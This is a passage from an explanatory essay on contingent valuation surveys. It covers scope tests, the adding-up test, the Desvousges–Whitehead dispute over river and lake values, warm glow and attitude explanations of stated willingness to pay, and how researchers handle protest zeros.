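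Burrows and colleagues proposed an elasticity cutoff of 0.2 in 2017, but Dugstad and colleagues reject it, arguing that it has no clear basis in theory or evidence. The increase in payment needed to meet a fixed cutoff also depends on how much larger the good is. For a hundredfold increase, an elasticity of 0.2 means people must be willing to pay 2.5 times as much, or about $200 in the bird experiment. For a doubling, they need to be willing to pay only 15% more, a difference that a survey of ordinary size could easily fail to detect.

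Dugstad and colleagues estimated elasticities of 0.13 to 0.58 in their own choice experiment on expanding renewable energy in Norway. The estimate varied with the statistical model, the region, the feature of the policy and the unit used to express the amount of wind power. They also examined ten choice experiments from environmental economics. Four used equations that assign the same value to every unit. This assumption forces the elasticity to be 1 whatever respondents think, so those results are not evidence that respondents were adequately sensitive to scope.

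The plausibility criterion excludes the bird experiment, whose elasticity is far below even the wider simulated range. But that range depends on the equations chosen, and a researcher who can always argue that a low elasticity is believable in context will seldom have to reject a survey. A stronger test would not depend on a guess about how fast value declines.

### The adding-up test

Suppose a person could have two goods, A and B. Let W(A) be WTP for A alone, W(A and B) WTP for both, and W(B after A) WTP for B by someone who already has A and has paid W(A) for it. By definition,

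v(M − W(A), A) = v(M, neither)

v(M − W(A) − W(B after A), A and B) = v(M − W(A), A)

v(M − W(A and B), A and B) = v(M, neither)

The first two lines imply that someone who pays W(A) + W(B after A) for both goods is exactly as well off as with neither. By the third line, the same is true of someone who pays W(A and B). More money always makes a person better off, so only one sum can have this property. Hence

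W(A and B) = W(A) + W(B after A).

The derivation does not depend on how fast value diminishes, whether the goods are substitutes or how rich the person is. All of these affect W(B after A), but respondents give that figure themselves in the test. The values of the two lakes add up ($60 + $30 = $90), and would still add up if the lakes were nearly interchangeable ($60 + $5 = $65).

The adding-up test is stricter than a scope test because it requires a particular total for the larger good, not just a higher one. Suppose people offer $80 for A, $88 for both A and B, and $80 for B once they have A. With large enough samples, these answers pass the scope test, but they fail the adding-up test because the separate offers total $160. *The scope test revisited* (2006) explains that people will respond to scope if their preferences are continuous, cover every pair of options and always favour more,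 but that a response to scope does not prove that their preferences are consistent.

Diamond described in 1996 how to run such a test. Researchers had used two surveys to value a partial and a complete cleanup of the Upper Clark Fork River Basin in Montana. He proposed a third, in which respondents are told that the government has already committed to the partial cleanup and that they will bear its cost, and are then asked what they would pay to make it complete. The value of the partial cleanup plus the value of the addition should almost exactly equal the value of the complete cleanup. A small difference is possible because everyone in the third survey pays the same stated cost for the partial cleanup, not the most they would be willing to pay, but such payments are too small a share of income to matter much.

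Diamond and his co-authors had already applied the idea in the wilderness survey that Baron describes. People offered as much for each further area as for the first, but hardly more for all three together than for one. Taken literally, their answers made the three areas worth up to three times as much separately as together. A survey could apply the same test to the northern parks. If four parks are enough to satisfy people, those who have paid for four should offer about a dollar for the other six.

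### A dispute over one damage assessment

In *Adequate responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation*, Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2012) returned to the panel's word "adequate". They objected that the usual scope test checks whether a response is statistically significant but not whether it is the right size. By their count, only three studies, including the one by Diamond and his co-authors, reported enough to judge the size.

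Desvousges, Mathews and Train also applied their criteria to a 2009 damage assessment by David Chapman and others, which had used in-person interviews to value two programs and found a significant response to scope. They subtracted the smaller value from the larger, treated the difference as the value of the additional improvement, and judged it too small. Chapman, Bishop and colleagues (2016), in *On the adequacy of scope test results*, replied that their critics had misunderstood the two programs and that the criteria could not be applied to the 2009 study.

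Even if the critics had read the programs correctly, two values are not enough for an adding-up test. If the third is calculated by subtracting one from the other, the parts always add up to the whole. The complaint that the difference was too small was therefore another judgment about plausibility. A test would require a survey that asked people directly about the additional improvement.

### Rivers and lakes in five versions

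Desvousges, Mathews and Train published such a survey in 2015. They adapted Chapman's questionnaire on water quality in rivers and lakes and put it online. Each respondent saw one of five versions, which offered either the whole program or one of its four successive parts, and voted for or against the program at a cost between $10 and $405. In *A Comment on "An Adding Up Test on Contingent Valuations of River and Lake Quality"* (2017), Whitehead reanalysed their data, which included 172 answers for the whole program and 159 for the second part.

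Desvousges, Mathews and Train used a lower-bound estimate similar to the one in the Alaska study. It gave $201 for the whole program and $610 for the sum of its four parts. Whitehead reproduced both figures and agreed that the survey fails on this estimate, but he disputed that it was an adding-up test. Someone valuing the second part should first learn that the government has provided the first part and that they have already paid for it. According to Whitehead, the questionnaire did not explain this, so people may have valued each part as if it were the only one. In that case theory does not require the parts to sum to the whole, and if they are substitutes, their sum should be larger.

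Substitution could in principle explain even a threefold gap. Suppose a household would pay about $136 for any improvement at all, plus about $16 for each part. It would then pay $152 for any part alone, $610 for the four parts added up and $201 for the whole program. The result is therefore damaging only if respondents understood that the earlier parts were already in place.

Whitehead's other objection concerned the quality of the data. In every version, support rose at least once when the cost rose. For the whole program, 61% voted yes at $45 and 69% at $80. With fewer than 30 people at each cost on average, some reversals will happen by chance, but respondents recruited from an online panel may also have paid little attention to the cost. The lower-bound method deals with reversals by merging the groups, which hides the problem. Whitehead fitted curves to the votes instead:

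| Estimate | Parts minus whole | t | Equality rejected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, negative values allowed | $168 | 1.12 | No |
| Mean, positive values only | $680 | 2.85 | Yes |
| Median | $187 | 1.05 | No |

He concluded that the survey passes in two of the three cases, which is too generous. In all three, the parts are valued at more than the whole. One gap is $168 with a t of 1.12, which implies a standard error of $150, so the true gap could be zero or $400. Failing to detect a violation with estimates this imprecise is not evidence that the values add up.

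### Twelve alleged mistakes

In 2020, *Ecological Economics* published Whitehead's comment together with *Reply to Whitehead*, in which Desvousges, Mathews and Train counted 12 mistakes in the comment and maintained that adding-up fails in every valid model once these are corrected. In *They doth protest too much, methinks* (2024), Whitehead concedes one of the 12 mistakes, which was to treat overlapping confidence intervals as proof that two values did not differ. The 95% intervals of two equally precise estimates overlap until the estimates are 3.9 standard errors apart, but the difference is already significant at 2.8.

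The critics were also right that the medians for the parts of a program need not add up to the median for the whole. Suppose each of three people values a different part at $90 and the other two parts at $0. The median for each part is $0, so the medians add up to $0, although everyone would pay $90 for all three parts together. When Desvousges, Mathews and Train properly simulated the median of the parts' total value, they got $4,904, about 24 times the median for the whole program. Whitehead answers that the data are too imprecise for this difference to count, since his recalculated interval for the whole program runs from $54 to $9,558.

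Their disagreement about negative values is harder to settle. If a model allows negative values, the second part reduces the total, because fewer than half of respondents voted for it even at the lowest cost. Desvousges, Mathews and Train find it implausible that many people would pay to avoid cleaner water. Whitehead replies that some may regard a government cleanup as a wasteful intrusion into private business. He also reports that counting the second part as zero does not change his result.

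Whitehead mainly corrects the confidence intervals, which he now calculates with a method that lets them extend further on one side than the other. When he allows only positive values, the parts add up to $1,114, and the interval for the whole program runs from $234 to $2,062. The total for the parts is within that interval, so he again finds no violation. But an interval that wide would include almost any result, so the survey can't confidently be called a failure or cited as a success.

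As in the 1990s, both sides had worked for parties to a dispute over an oil spill. Whitehead writes that after the 2010 *Deepwater Horizon* blowout, BP funded the work of Desvousges, Mathews and Train to discredit contingent valuation. Whitehead himself had consulted for the State of Florida on the damage from that spill.

Much greater precision is possible. For the whole program, Chapman's in-person interviews gave an interval of only $237 to $320. An adding-up test of that quality would be expensive, because a program with four parts needs five versions of the survey, and respondents to the later versions must believe that they already have the earlier parts and have paid for them. Whitehead doubts that many people could keep all this in mind. He adds that it has been difficult to get values to add up in laboratory experiments, even for ordinary market goods.

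## What the stated sums express: economic value, moral satisfaction or attitude

If a shopper offers $80 to save 2,000 birds and would have offered about the same to save 200,000, her answer has several possible explanations. She may want birds saved but care little how many. She may be paying for the feeling of having helped, or expressing a strong opinion about oil and wildlife as a dollar amount. She may also be valuing something other than what the booklet describes. The most useful experiments are those in which these explanations would lead to different answers.

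### Buying moral satisfaction

After their telephone survey, Kahneman and Knetsch tested whether people answer valuation questions to gain a sense of moral satisfaction. One group stated their WTP for various causes, and another rated the satisfaction they would get from contributing to each. Kahneman and Ritov (1994) report in *Determinants of Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods* that the causes with high ratings tended to attract the largest sums. But ordinary economic value would produce the same pattern, since people who badly want a lake cleaned will also be more pleased to help clean it.

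Nickerson raised a different objection, that Kahneman and Knetsch had compared group averages to test a hypothesis about individuals. A correlation between averages need not hold within any one person's answers. Suppose two people each offer $2, $1 and $0 to three causes and expect satisfaction of 0, 1 and 2, while a third offers $0, $50 and $100 and expects satisfaction of 0, 5 and 10. The average sum and the average satisfaction then rise together, although two of the three people offer less where they expect more satisfaction.

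Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, answer this type of objection with a study by Payne and others. In surveys of realistic length, 190 people stated their WTP for five goods, including salmon, wolves and the air over the Grand Canyon, in one session and rated the goods in another, two weeks apart. Within individuals, the median correlation between ratings and WTP was 0.51, so people tended to offer more for goods they rated highly. However, the ratings covered importance, seriousness, use value and existence value, not the satisfaction of giving, so the study does not answer Nickerson's objection to the original hypothesis.

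### Warm glow

The economist James Andreoni formalized the idea of moral satisfaction in 1989 while trying to explain charity. Accepted theory implied that each dollar the government spent on a cause would replace a dollar of private gifts, but the data did not fit this prediction. Andreoni proposed that people also gain a benefit, known as warm glow, from the act of giving.

Bishop (2018), in *Warm Glow, Good Feelings, and Contingent Valuation*, applies the model to surveys, using gifts for the protection of grizzly bears as his example. In simplified form, let v(m, G, g) be the welfare of someone who has m left to spend on other things, when total gifts are G and her own gift is g. Suppose she starts with m = M and has given nothing. If another donor adds g, the extra protection is worth the sum A to her, where

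v(M − A, G + g, 0) = v(M, G, 0).

Now suppose she gives g herself, but another donor cuts back by the same amount, so the bears gain nothing. The act of giving is worth the sum W to her, where

v(M − W, G, g) = v(M, G, 0).

For a pure altruist, A is positive and W is zero. For a pure egoist, A is zero and W is positive. For an impure altruist, both are positive.

Bishop argues that warm glow would rarely make people insensitive to scope. A pure egoist, who pays only for the warm glow, would offer the same for any number of bears, but anyone who cares about the bears at all will offer more for a larger program. He is right about the direction of the effect, but it could be so small that warm glow can still cause failed scope tests, even if nobody is a pure egoist. Suppose that $70 of an $80 offer is for warm glow and $10 is for the bears. If a larger program doubles the second part, the offer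 rises to $90, an increase of 12.5% that an ordinary survey could easily miss.

Nunes and Schokkaert (2001), in *Warm Glow and Embedding in Contingent Valuation*, tried to measure warm glow and remove it. In 1997 they surveyed 1,678 Portuguese households about keeping commercial tourism out of the Alentejo Natural Park. Respondents voted on protecting the park's wilderness areas, its recreation areas, or both. Mean willingness to pay was 9,800 escudos for the wilderness areas, 7,600 for the recreation areas and 9,300 for both, so the survey failed the scope test.

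Respondents also said how far they agreed with 26 statements. Nunes and Schokkaert used factor analysis, which groups statements that people tend to answer alike, to score each person's interest in using the park, concern for its existence, and warm glow. The warm glow score depended mainly on five statements, such as being happy with oneself after giving to a national fund-raising campaign. Nunes and Schokkaert then estimated what each respondent would have offered with the warm glow score of a "Mr. Scrooge" who completely disagrees with all five. The means fell to roughly 3,500 and 2,700 escudos for the single areas and 6,000 for both. They called these adjusted values "dry", and "cold" in the published version, *Identifying the warm glow effect in contingent valuation*. The adjusted values passed the scope test, and the means for the single areas added up to nearly the same amount as the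 mean for both.

The scope effect found after removing warm glow is uncertain. In the model, a warm glow score one standard deviation higher raised a person's offer by 71% for the wilderness, 56% for the recreation areas and 27% for both. Removing warm glow therefore reduced the value of the joint program least, which produced the scope effect. But a statistical test did not reject the hypothesis that the three warm glow effects were equal. If they are equal, removing warm glow reduces all three values by the same proportion, and protecting both areas is still worth no more than protecting the wilderness alone. The score may also measure more than warm glow, since people who give readily to campaigns may care more about other people and about nature. Nunes and Schokkaert call the results for the dry values provisional.

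Warm glow should also depend on how people pay, because a tax gives them less reason to feel generous than a gift does. In *Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, Guagnano, Dietz and Stern (1994) found that a psychological model of altruism explained what people said they would pay for environmental quality, except when the payments were taxes. Bishop knows of only one experiment on warm glow from paying taxes, and it found none. In the Portuguese survey, however, Nunes and Schokkaert report only minor differences between a voluntary fund and a tax, so weak responses to scope were not confined to gifts.

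Critics of contingent valuation often use "warm glow" more loosely, to suggest that a respondent can enjoy supporting a good cause for free because nobody will collect the money. Bishop calls this the "good feelings" hypothesis and objects that similar anomalies occur with private goods, where there is no good cause to support. In a British survey about road safety, people offered little more for three times the reduction in their risk of injury (29% more according to Kahneman and colleagues, 20% according to Baron).

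Bishop also cites two laboratory experiments in which people paid real money for things they would keep. One used restaurant vouchers for a main course and a dessert, and the other, by Clark and Friesen, used bundles of orange juice, pens and a disposable camera. In both, the value of a good depended on whether people valued it alone or as part of a bundle. When Clark and Friesen's bundles went to charity instead, the inconsistency disappeared, which is the reverse of what the good feelings hypothesis implies. Moral feelings may still inflate some answers, but embedding and insensitivity to scope can occur without them.

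### Attitudes expressed in dollars

In psychology, an attitude is a tendency to evaluate something favourably or unfavourably. People can have equally favourable attitudes to the Grand Canyon and to national parks in general, even though the parks include the canyon. Kahneman and Ritov proposed that stated WTP expresses such attitudes on a dollar scale.

In 1991 they recruited 1,441 visitors to the Exploratorium, a science museum in San Francisco. The questionnaires described 37 problems in the style of newspaper headlines, most of them followed by one sentence about a possible intervention. For example, pollution was threatening the peregrine falcon, and the intervention was to support a special program to protect it. Separate groups stated a voluntary contribution, their political support for the intervention, the satisfaction they would expect from contributing, or the importance of the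 problem. Kahneman and Ritov ranked the problems by the average answer on each measure and correlated the rankings:

| | WTP | Political support | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political support | 0.84 | | |
| Importance | 0.76 | 0.84 | |
| Satisfaction | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.85 |

Rankings based on resampled answers to a single measure correlated with each other at between 0.85 and 0.90. Rankings from different measures therefore agreed almost as closely as rankings from the same measure.

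This does not rule out economic value, since people can be expected to pay more to solve problems they consider important. The people who rated importance saw only the problem, yet their ranking came close to the ranking by WTP. This is more telling, because it suggests that the sums depended little on what the money would achieve. But the respondents who stated WTP read only a sentence about each intervention, so they had little information beyond the problem itself.

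The size of the sums is a greater problem for the economic interpretation. After Kahneman and Ritov capped answers at $100, mean WTP ranged from $2.24 for a threat to Spanish moss to $23.96 for the destruction of South American rain forests. They considered this ratio of about ten to one implausibly small for such different problems. Differences between problems accounted for only 4% of the variance in WTP, compared with 16% of the variance in importance ratings. Another 46% of the variance in WTP arose because some people named higher sums than others across all the problems.

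Two people may feel the same about every problem on the list, but one may consider $5 a serious contribution and the other $50. Kahneman and colleagues compare this to experiments in which people assign numbers to the loudness of tones without a common unit. Someone who uses higher numbers throughout does not hear louder sounds than the others. If people choose their dollar units just as arbitrarily, the average sums can rank problems correctly but cannot show whether a program is worth its cost. Income could justify some of the differences between people's sums, but Kahneman and colleagues report that it usually correlates weakly or not at all with stated WTP.

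They found similar results when 899 people eligible for jury service considered cases in which companies had injured someone. Differences between cases explained 49% of the variance in ratings of how severely to punish the company, but only 6% in dollar awards. These respondents were not buying anything, so consumer theory does not apply to their answers. The similarity supports the view that stated sums express attitudes, though people with real preferences can also use a dollar scale badly.

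In another part of the museum study, people offered more for part of a problem than for the whole. Different groups read that pollution was harming the fertility of reptiles, sea turtles or lizards on the Mexican coast, or that a type of cancer was becoming more common in general, among the young or among the old. As Kahneman and Ritov expected, people offered the most for turtles and young patients. Someone who wants to protect turtles but doesn't care about lizards should pay the same for all reptiles as for turtles. However, respondents may have doubted that a general reptile program would spend much on turtles, and a single sentence was too little to remove that doubt.

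### Judging by a typical example

Kahneman and colleagues suggest that people who read about the oil ponds imagine a single exhausted bird, its feathers soaked in oil. Their feelings about that bird determine the sum they state, and the number of birds hardly matters unless something draws attention to it. People judge other things similarly. When they look back on a painful medical procedure, for instance, they tend to judge it by a typical moment and neglect how long it lasted.

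When people do notice the amount, this explanation predicts, unusually, that a larger amount will add to the sums they state rather than multiply them. Suppose someone would give $4 to reverse a small decline in dolphins and $2 to reverse a similar decline in a less popular species. If reversing a larger decline is worth twice as much, the sums should rise to $8 and $4, and the gap between the species should widen. Someone who merely counts the large decline as a further reason to give might add $2 to each, for sums of $6 and $4, which leaves the gap at $2.

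Kahneman and Ritov tested this in unpublished research. Some respondents rated the importance of declines in various species, and others said how much of a $40 contribution to a general environmental fund they would divert to restore each species. On both measures, the effects of a species' popularity and the size of its decline were almost perfectly additive, so the gap between popular and less popular species did not widen as the decline grew. The limits on both scales may have compressed the highest answers, but answers based on a value per animal would not normally follow this pattern.

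Feelings also depend on what people compare the problem with. Kahneman and Ritov made seven pairs of problems, each with one ecological and one public health problem. Among people who stated different sums for the two, only 41% offered more for the health problem. When other people had to choose which project to keep, 66% of choices favoured health. Consistent preferences would not reverse in this way, although some people may consider health more important and still think someone else should pay for it.

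A later experiment avoided that difficulty by asking for a contribution every time. Respondents considered damage to coral reefs and a rise in multiple myeloma, a cancer, in either order. The mean offer was $45 for the reefs and $69 for the cancer when each came first, and $59 and $109 when each came second. Respondents were supposed to treat the second problem as the only one they would be asked to support, yet the gap between the problems roughly doubled once they had seen both.

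Anchoring, the influence of a number people have just considered, is weaker evidence. In a study by Green and others, museum visitors first said whether they would pay a certain sum to save 50,000 seabirds a year, and then named the most they would pay. The mean was $20.30 after a question about $5 and $143.12 after one about $400. But the same procedure moved estimates of the height of California's tallest redwood from 282 to 844 feet. The tree has a definite height, so anchoring shows that people are unsure of an answer but doesn't show that none exists.

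### The importance of the type of good

Baron's explanation gives feelings a smaller role. He thinks people have a general idea of how important a type of good is, which Baron and Greene call its prominence, and choose a sum to match without considering how much of the good is on offer. Most people say life is more important than money, but they would not spend $100,000 to extend a random patient's life by an hour.

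Baron and Greene first tested whether people had mistaken the valuation question for a charity appeal. When people give to charity, each dollar buys a little more of the good, so the size of the whole program matters less. They told respondents that the program's size was fixed and that it would go ahead only if more than half were willing to pay their share of the cost. If respondents had been thinking of a donation, these instructions should have made them more sensitive to the amount of the good, but the instructions had no such effect.

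Other researchers have found that people ignore units in similar ways. Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff asked people to express the seriousness of different types of death as a multiple of either $10,000 or $1 million. The multiples were the same for both units, so the implied value of a death differed by a factor of 100. In New Zealand, Kemp and Willetts asked one group to rate the total usefulness of government services and another to rate their usefulness per dollar. The services ranged from retirement income, at NZ$4,314 million, to the symphony orchestra, at NZ$8 million. Both sets of ratings correlated 0.55 with the logarithm of cost, as if both groups had rated importance.

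If prominence is the cause, people should respond more to the amount when it is harder to ignore. Baron and Greene asked what extra tax people would pay to prevent cuts in government programs. The sums varied more with the size of the cut when respondents had chosen the percentage themselves than when the questionnaire supplied it. Kahneman and colleagues can also explain this, since they expect people to use a number once they notice it. The two explanations are hard to separate by experiment, but Kahneman and colleagues consider insensitivity to scope inevitable, while Baron thinks better questions could reduce it.

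Prominence does not explain every result. In one of Baron and Greene's experiments, the sums people offered separately for insurance covering transplants and insurance covering expensive cancer treatments added up to $180, but people offered only $155 for both together. When the questionnaire first reminded them of the full range of coverage, the separate sums added up to $165 and the offer for both was $163. People may therefore overvalue a good partly because they forget about similar ones, though forgetting cannot explain why the amount of a single good has so little effect.

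### Respondents who valued a different good

Some respondents may have a consistent value for something other than what the researcher described. They may treat one bay as a symbol of all polluted coasts, doubt that the program will work, or believe that saving part of a resource will save the rest. Unlike the other explanations, these imply that the anomaly should disappear once the researcher knows what people had in mind.

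In a survey about wolves in northern Wisconsin, Heberlein and others found that local people would pay more to increase a population of about 200 wolves to 300 than to increase it to 800. The researchers investigated further and learned that many people feared the larger population would threaten their pets, livestock and deer. These people had understood the numbers and preferred fewer wolves, although the result by itself looks like an extreme failure to respond to scope.

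Doubts about whether a program will succeed can also lead people to offer equal sums for programs of different sizes. If people think a small program has a 90% chance of success and one with twice the benefit has a 45% chance, the expected benefits are equal, so it is reasonable to offer the same sum for each.

People who believe that saving a part is enough would also offer no more for the whole than for the part. But that belief cannot explain the wilderness survey by Diamond and colleagues, in which people offered as much for each additional area as for the first.

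Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues tested whether people respond to the amount of a good when the question takes a different form. People offered similar sums to preserve 110 or 10,000 acres of wetland in New Jersey. But when people compared the wetland directly with protecting the Chesapeake Bay watershed, the larger area was somewhat more attractive. Some respondents had evidently understood the acreage and believed it enough to use it, even though it had little effect on the sums. The evidence is limited, as Baron points out, because they did not test whether the two types of question differed significantly in their sensitivity to acreage.

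### Whether motives matter

Many economists reply that it does not matter why people would pay. Nunes and Schokkaert quote Kenneth Arrow's principle that individuals may rank social states "by whatever standards" they consider relevant. On this view, someone who would pay to save otters out of moral duty values them as truly as someone who likes to watch them. Bishop applies the same reasoning to warm glow, arguing that if paying a tax for grizzly bears makes people happier, their happiness is a benefit of the policy that the survey should count. He adds that the survey must then use the same payment method as the policy, because gifts and taxes may produce different amounts of warm glow.

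This is a good defence of moral motives that concern the otters themselves, but it is less convincing for warm glow when a court is assessing damage. If $70 of an $80 offer reflects satisfaction from contributing, an oil spill that kills the birds does not deprive anyone of that satisfaction, and a polluter who paid $80 per household would overcompensate each one by $70.

The reply also creates a problem when a government has to choose between programs. If any good cause would provide the same $70 of warm glow, only the remaining $10 is a reason to choose this one. And if people get no more warm glow from ten causes than from one, adding up the sums from ten separate surveys counts the same $70 ten times.

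Arrow's principle that all motives are legitimate also assumes that people have a consistent ranking to respect. Someone may rank reefs above cancer treatment for any reason. But if their ranking reverses when they see the same two projects side by side, the principle gives the analyst no basis for choosing between the two rankings.

### Flat values and attitudes

A person can have a real economic value for a good that hardly rises with the amount of the good. Someone might pay $50 a year for a device that prevents one death per million drivers and the same for one that prevents ten. If she values both devices equally, she should pay $50 for each death prevented per million drivers with the first and $5 with the second.

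Baron and Greene asked people how much they would pay per death prevented by a device, and the amount did not depend on whether the device prevented one death or ten. These answers implied that preventing ten deaths was worth ten times as much as preventing one. People asked for a total instead gave sums that varied far less with the number of deaths prevented, so no single set of values can produce both results.

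Baron and Greene also reversed the question by asking how high a risk would have to be before people would pay $50 or $500 a year to remove it. If value rises more slowly than the size of the risk removed, the risk has to rise by a larger factor than the payment. With a scope elasticity of 0.5, for instance, people would pay ten times as much only for a risk 100 times as high. Baron and Greene found no sign that the risks rose by a larger factor than the payments.

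As with the two lakes, willingness to accept compensation (WTA) for losing two close substitutes should be more than twice WTA for losing one. In Baron and Greene's experiments it was less than twice as much, which neither a flat value nor a limited budget can explain.

These were short hypothetical questions, many of them about personal safety, so they cannot prove that every flat result in a long environmental interview reflects an attitude. The wolf survey shows that some do not. But researchers could use the same checks in such interviews. In the bird survey, for example, $80 for 2,000 birds is 4 cents a bird, and $88 for 200,000 is about 0.04 cents a bird. Respondents who really valued the two programs almost equally would name a price per bird about 90 times lower for the larger one.

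## Protest answers and the refusal to trade off

Researchers cannot calculate a price per bird for a respondent who names no sum. Some shoppers gave no figure, and others wrote zero as a protest (8% of respondents in the bird survey and 12% in the oil spill survey). Desvousges and his team left all these people out of their averages. Most researchers do the same, although excluding people assumes something about what they would have paid.

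### Why people offer nothing

Someone may offer nothing for a cleaner river because she does not care about it or has no money to spare. Economists call her answer a true zero in either case, since the most she would give up is nothing. Her neighbour may want the river clean but refuse to pay through his water bill because he thinks the water company already makes too much profit. Others believe the polluter or the government should pay. Some think it is wrong to put a price on a river at all, and some say they don't know.

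Respondents who object to the bill, or to who pays it, could place any value on the river. Those who refuse to price the river may believe it matters more than money, or may only dislike the survey. "I don't know" is the hardest answer to interpret. The respondent may have a value but be unable to put it in dollars, or may never have formed one, in which case there is no value to recover.

People can also protest by stating a huge sum. Frey and Pirscher (2019), in *Distinguishing protest responses in contingent valuation*, asked people in Germany how much more they would pay for eggs and meat if farmers treated the animals better. Twenty people entered numbers such as 9999999. When respondents explained that the number meant they were willing to pay a lot, Frey and Pirscher cut it to €30 for the questions about chickens and €100 for those about pigs.

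### Sorting the zeros

Researchers usually separate protests from true zeros by asking people why they offered nothing. Halstead, Luloff and Stevens, in *Protest Bidders in Contingent Valuation* (1992), did this in a mail survey about wildlife in New England. One version asked people to suppose that the bald eagle would disappear from the region without a private trust fund, and whether they would give the fund a stated amount each year for five years. Those who said no could name a smaller amount or choose one of these reasons:

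- the eagle should be preserved, but with money from taxes and licence fees
- the eagle is worth nothing to me
- preserving the eagle is important to me, but I refuse to place a dollar value on it
- another reason, in their own words.

The analysis covered 305 people, who answered about eagles, coyotes or wild turkeys, and 207 of them offered nothing. Halstead and colleagues classed 98 of these as protesters. Of the 98, about 62 wanted the money to come from taxes and fees, and about 36 refused to name a dollar value. The list of reasons may have produced some of these protests, because a respondent who does not want to pay can choose a reason that sounds better than "worth nothing to me".

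Researchers also disagree about which reasons count as a protest. Rankin and Robinson (2018), in *Accounting for Protest Zeros in Contingent Valuation Studies*, reviewed 38 surveys and found no agreed rule:

| Reason for offering nothing | Counted as a true zero in | Counted as a protest in |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot afford to pay | Most studies | One study |
| Distrusts the program or doubts that it will work | A study on adding folate to flour | A study in agriculture |
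| Finds the good too difficult to value | One study | Several other studies |

Even a consistent rule for classifying refusals may not separate people who value the good from people who don't. In *Threatened Bird Valuation in Australia*, 353 of 645 respondents refused to contribute to a fund for threatened birds. The researchers counted a refusal as a true zero if the person already supported bird conservation in other ways, and as a protest if the person would not give to any such fund. But people who already support bird conservation clearly value the birds, while some who never give to funds may not care about birds at all.

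Most surveys ask for reasons only from people who offered zero, so they miss those who object but offer to pay anyway. Frey and Pirscher asked nearly everyone. Of their 1,335 respondents, 8.7% counted as protesters when the definition required both a zero offer and a protest reason, and 32.3% when a protest reason was enough. The broader group still offered an average of €2.67 extra per kilo of pork to give pigs more space, not much less than the whole sample's average of €2.89.

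### How many people protest, and who they are

Frey and Pirscher put the usual share of protesters at about 20%, and the review of 157 studies that they cite reports an average of 18%. *Long-term evolution of preferences for conservation projects in the Seto Inland Sea* reports a median of 16% in earlier work, with a range of zero to 59%. Differences in coding rules must account for some of that range, so these figures alone don't show which goods provoke the most protest.

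Researchers have not found a reliable profile of protesters. In New England, protesters tended to be older and have lower incomes than other respondents. In Germany, people who offered zero also had lower incomes, but they were younger and more often women. Rankin and Robinson cite several studies in which men protested more and several others in which sex made no difference. Using a statistical model with 17 characteristics, Halstead and colleagues correctly identified only 28% of the protesters.

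Protesters seem to care somewhat less about the good than people who pay. On a scale of environmental concern from 5 to 45, the German protesters who offered zero averaged 37.2 and the other respondents averaged 38.3. In New England, 24% of protesters had given money for wildlife in the previous year, compared with 38% of the other respondents. The average gift was $11.61 for protesters and $34.00 for the others.

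By contrast, 36% of those who refused to name a dollar value had donated, and their average gift was $27.58. People who wanted the money to come from taxes and fees had given only $5.23 on average. The numbers are small, but they suggest that people who refuse to price wildlife may still spend money on it, since they can donate without saying what it is worth.

### What the coding does to the average

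Suppose that, of 1,000 survey respondents, 600 offer an average of $50, 200 give true zeros and 200 protest. The offers add up to $30,000. If the researcher drops the protesters, the mean is $30,000/800 = $37.50. If the researcher counts them as zeros, it is $30,000/1,000 = $30. If the researcher assumes they would offer the same average as the people who pay, they add 200 × $50 = $10,000, and the mean is $40,000/1,000 = $40.

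If protesters would really have paid an average of x, the mean is

(30,000 + 200x) / 1,000 = 30 + 0.2x.

Dropping protesters gives the right mean only if their average value is $37.50, the same as everyone else's. The overall mean could also exceed $40. If people protest because the good matters greatly to them, and their average value is $100, the overall mean is $50. For 100 million households, the choice between a mean of $30 and one of $40 changes the total by $1 billion.

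In the New England survey, the average offer was $9.80 with protesters counted as zero and $14.46 without them. In Germany, excluding people who protested with a zero made less difference, raising the average premium for pork from €2.89 to €3.09. Excluding people who offered unusually large sums lowered the average to €2.10.

In a referendum question, a protester's "no" looks the same as the "no" of someone who finds the cost too high. Suppose 30% of the sample are protesters who refuse at any cost, while 90% of the other respondents would accept a low cost and 20% a high one. Observed support is then 63% at the low cost and 14% at the high one. The log-odds of a yes fall by 2.3 between the two costs, instead of 3.6 without the protesters, so the fitted curve is flatter. A flatter curve has a longer tail of high values, which can raise the estimated mean willingness to pay even though the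 protesters lower support at every cost.

This may explain an odd result in New England. When Halstead and colleagues fitted a curve to the logarithm of cost, dropping the protesters lowered mean WTP from $20.43 to $15.77, although the median rose from $7 to $9. When they fitted the curve to cost itself, the mean rose from $7.93 to $11.66. Dropping protesters therefore does not always raise the estimate.

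### Estimating the missing values

Strazzera, Scarpa and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling Zero Bids in Contingent Valuation Surveys*, recommend asking everyone who offers zero why they did so, then correcting for protest with a sample selection model. The best-known version, James Heckman's, uses one equation for whether a person answers the valuation question and another for the amount they offer, and allows the two to be related.

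Let w be what a person would pay, with an average of μ among similar people and a standard deviation of σ. Let Φ(k) be the probability that the person answers, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and let φ(k) be the height of the normal curve at k. If ρ is the correlation between the unexplained part of w and the unexplained tendency to answer, then

average w among those who answer = μ + ρσφ(k)/Φ(k).

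In the example above, 80% answer, so k is 0.84 and φ(k) is 0.28. Suppose σ is $40 and ρ is 0.5, which means that people who value the good more are also more willing to answer. Those who answer then average 0.5 × $40 × 0.28/0.8 = $7 more than the whole sample. Their mean is $37.50, so the mean for everyone is $30.50, which implies that the protesters would have paid only $2.50 on average. If ρ is zero, dropping the protesters does no harm. If ρ is −0.5, the mean is $44.50 and the protesters would have paid $72.50. (The example ignores the fact that offers cannot fall below zero.)

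The result therefore depends on ρ, which the analyst must estimate without seeing what any protester would pay. The estimate is most credible when some known characteristic of respondents affects their chance of protesting but not how much they value the good. Distrust of a water company may not meet this condition, because people who distrust the company may also expect less from its reservoir and so be willing to pay less for it.

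Rankin and Robinson describe multiple imputation and the double-hurdle model as alternatives. In multiple imputation, the analyst fills each gap with several plausible values based on the other answers, and one study found less bias this way than with Heckman's model. The double-hurdle model treats the decision to take part and the choice of a sum as separate steps, and a review of health economics considered it the most suitable method. But if personal characteristics explain as little as they did in New England, imputed values will be close to the average of those who paid, whatever protesters think. Halstead and colleagues suggest publishing a range instead, counting protesters as zero for the lower estimate and giving them the sample's average or imputed values for the upper one.

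### Talking people out of a protest

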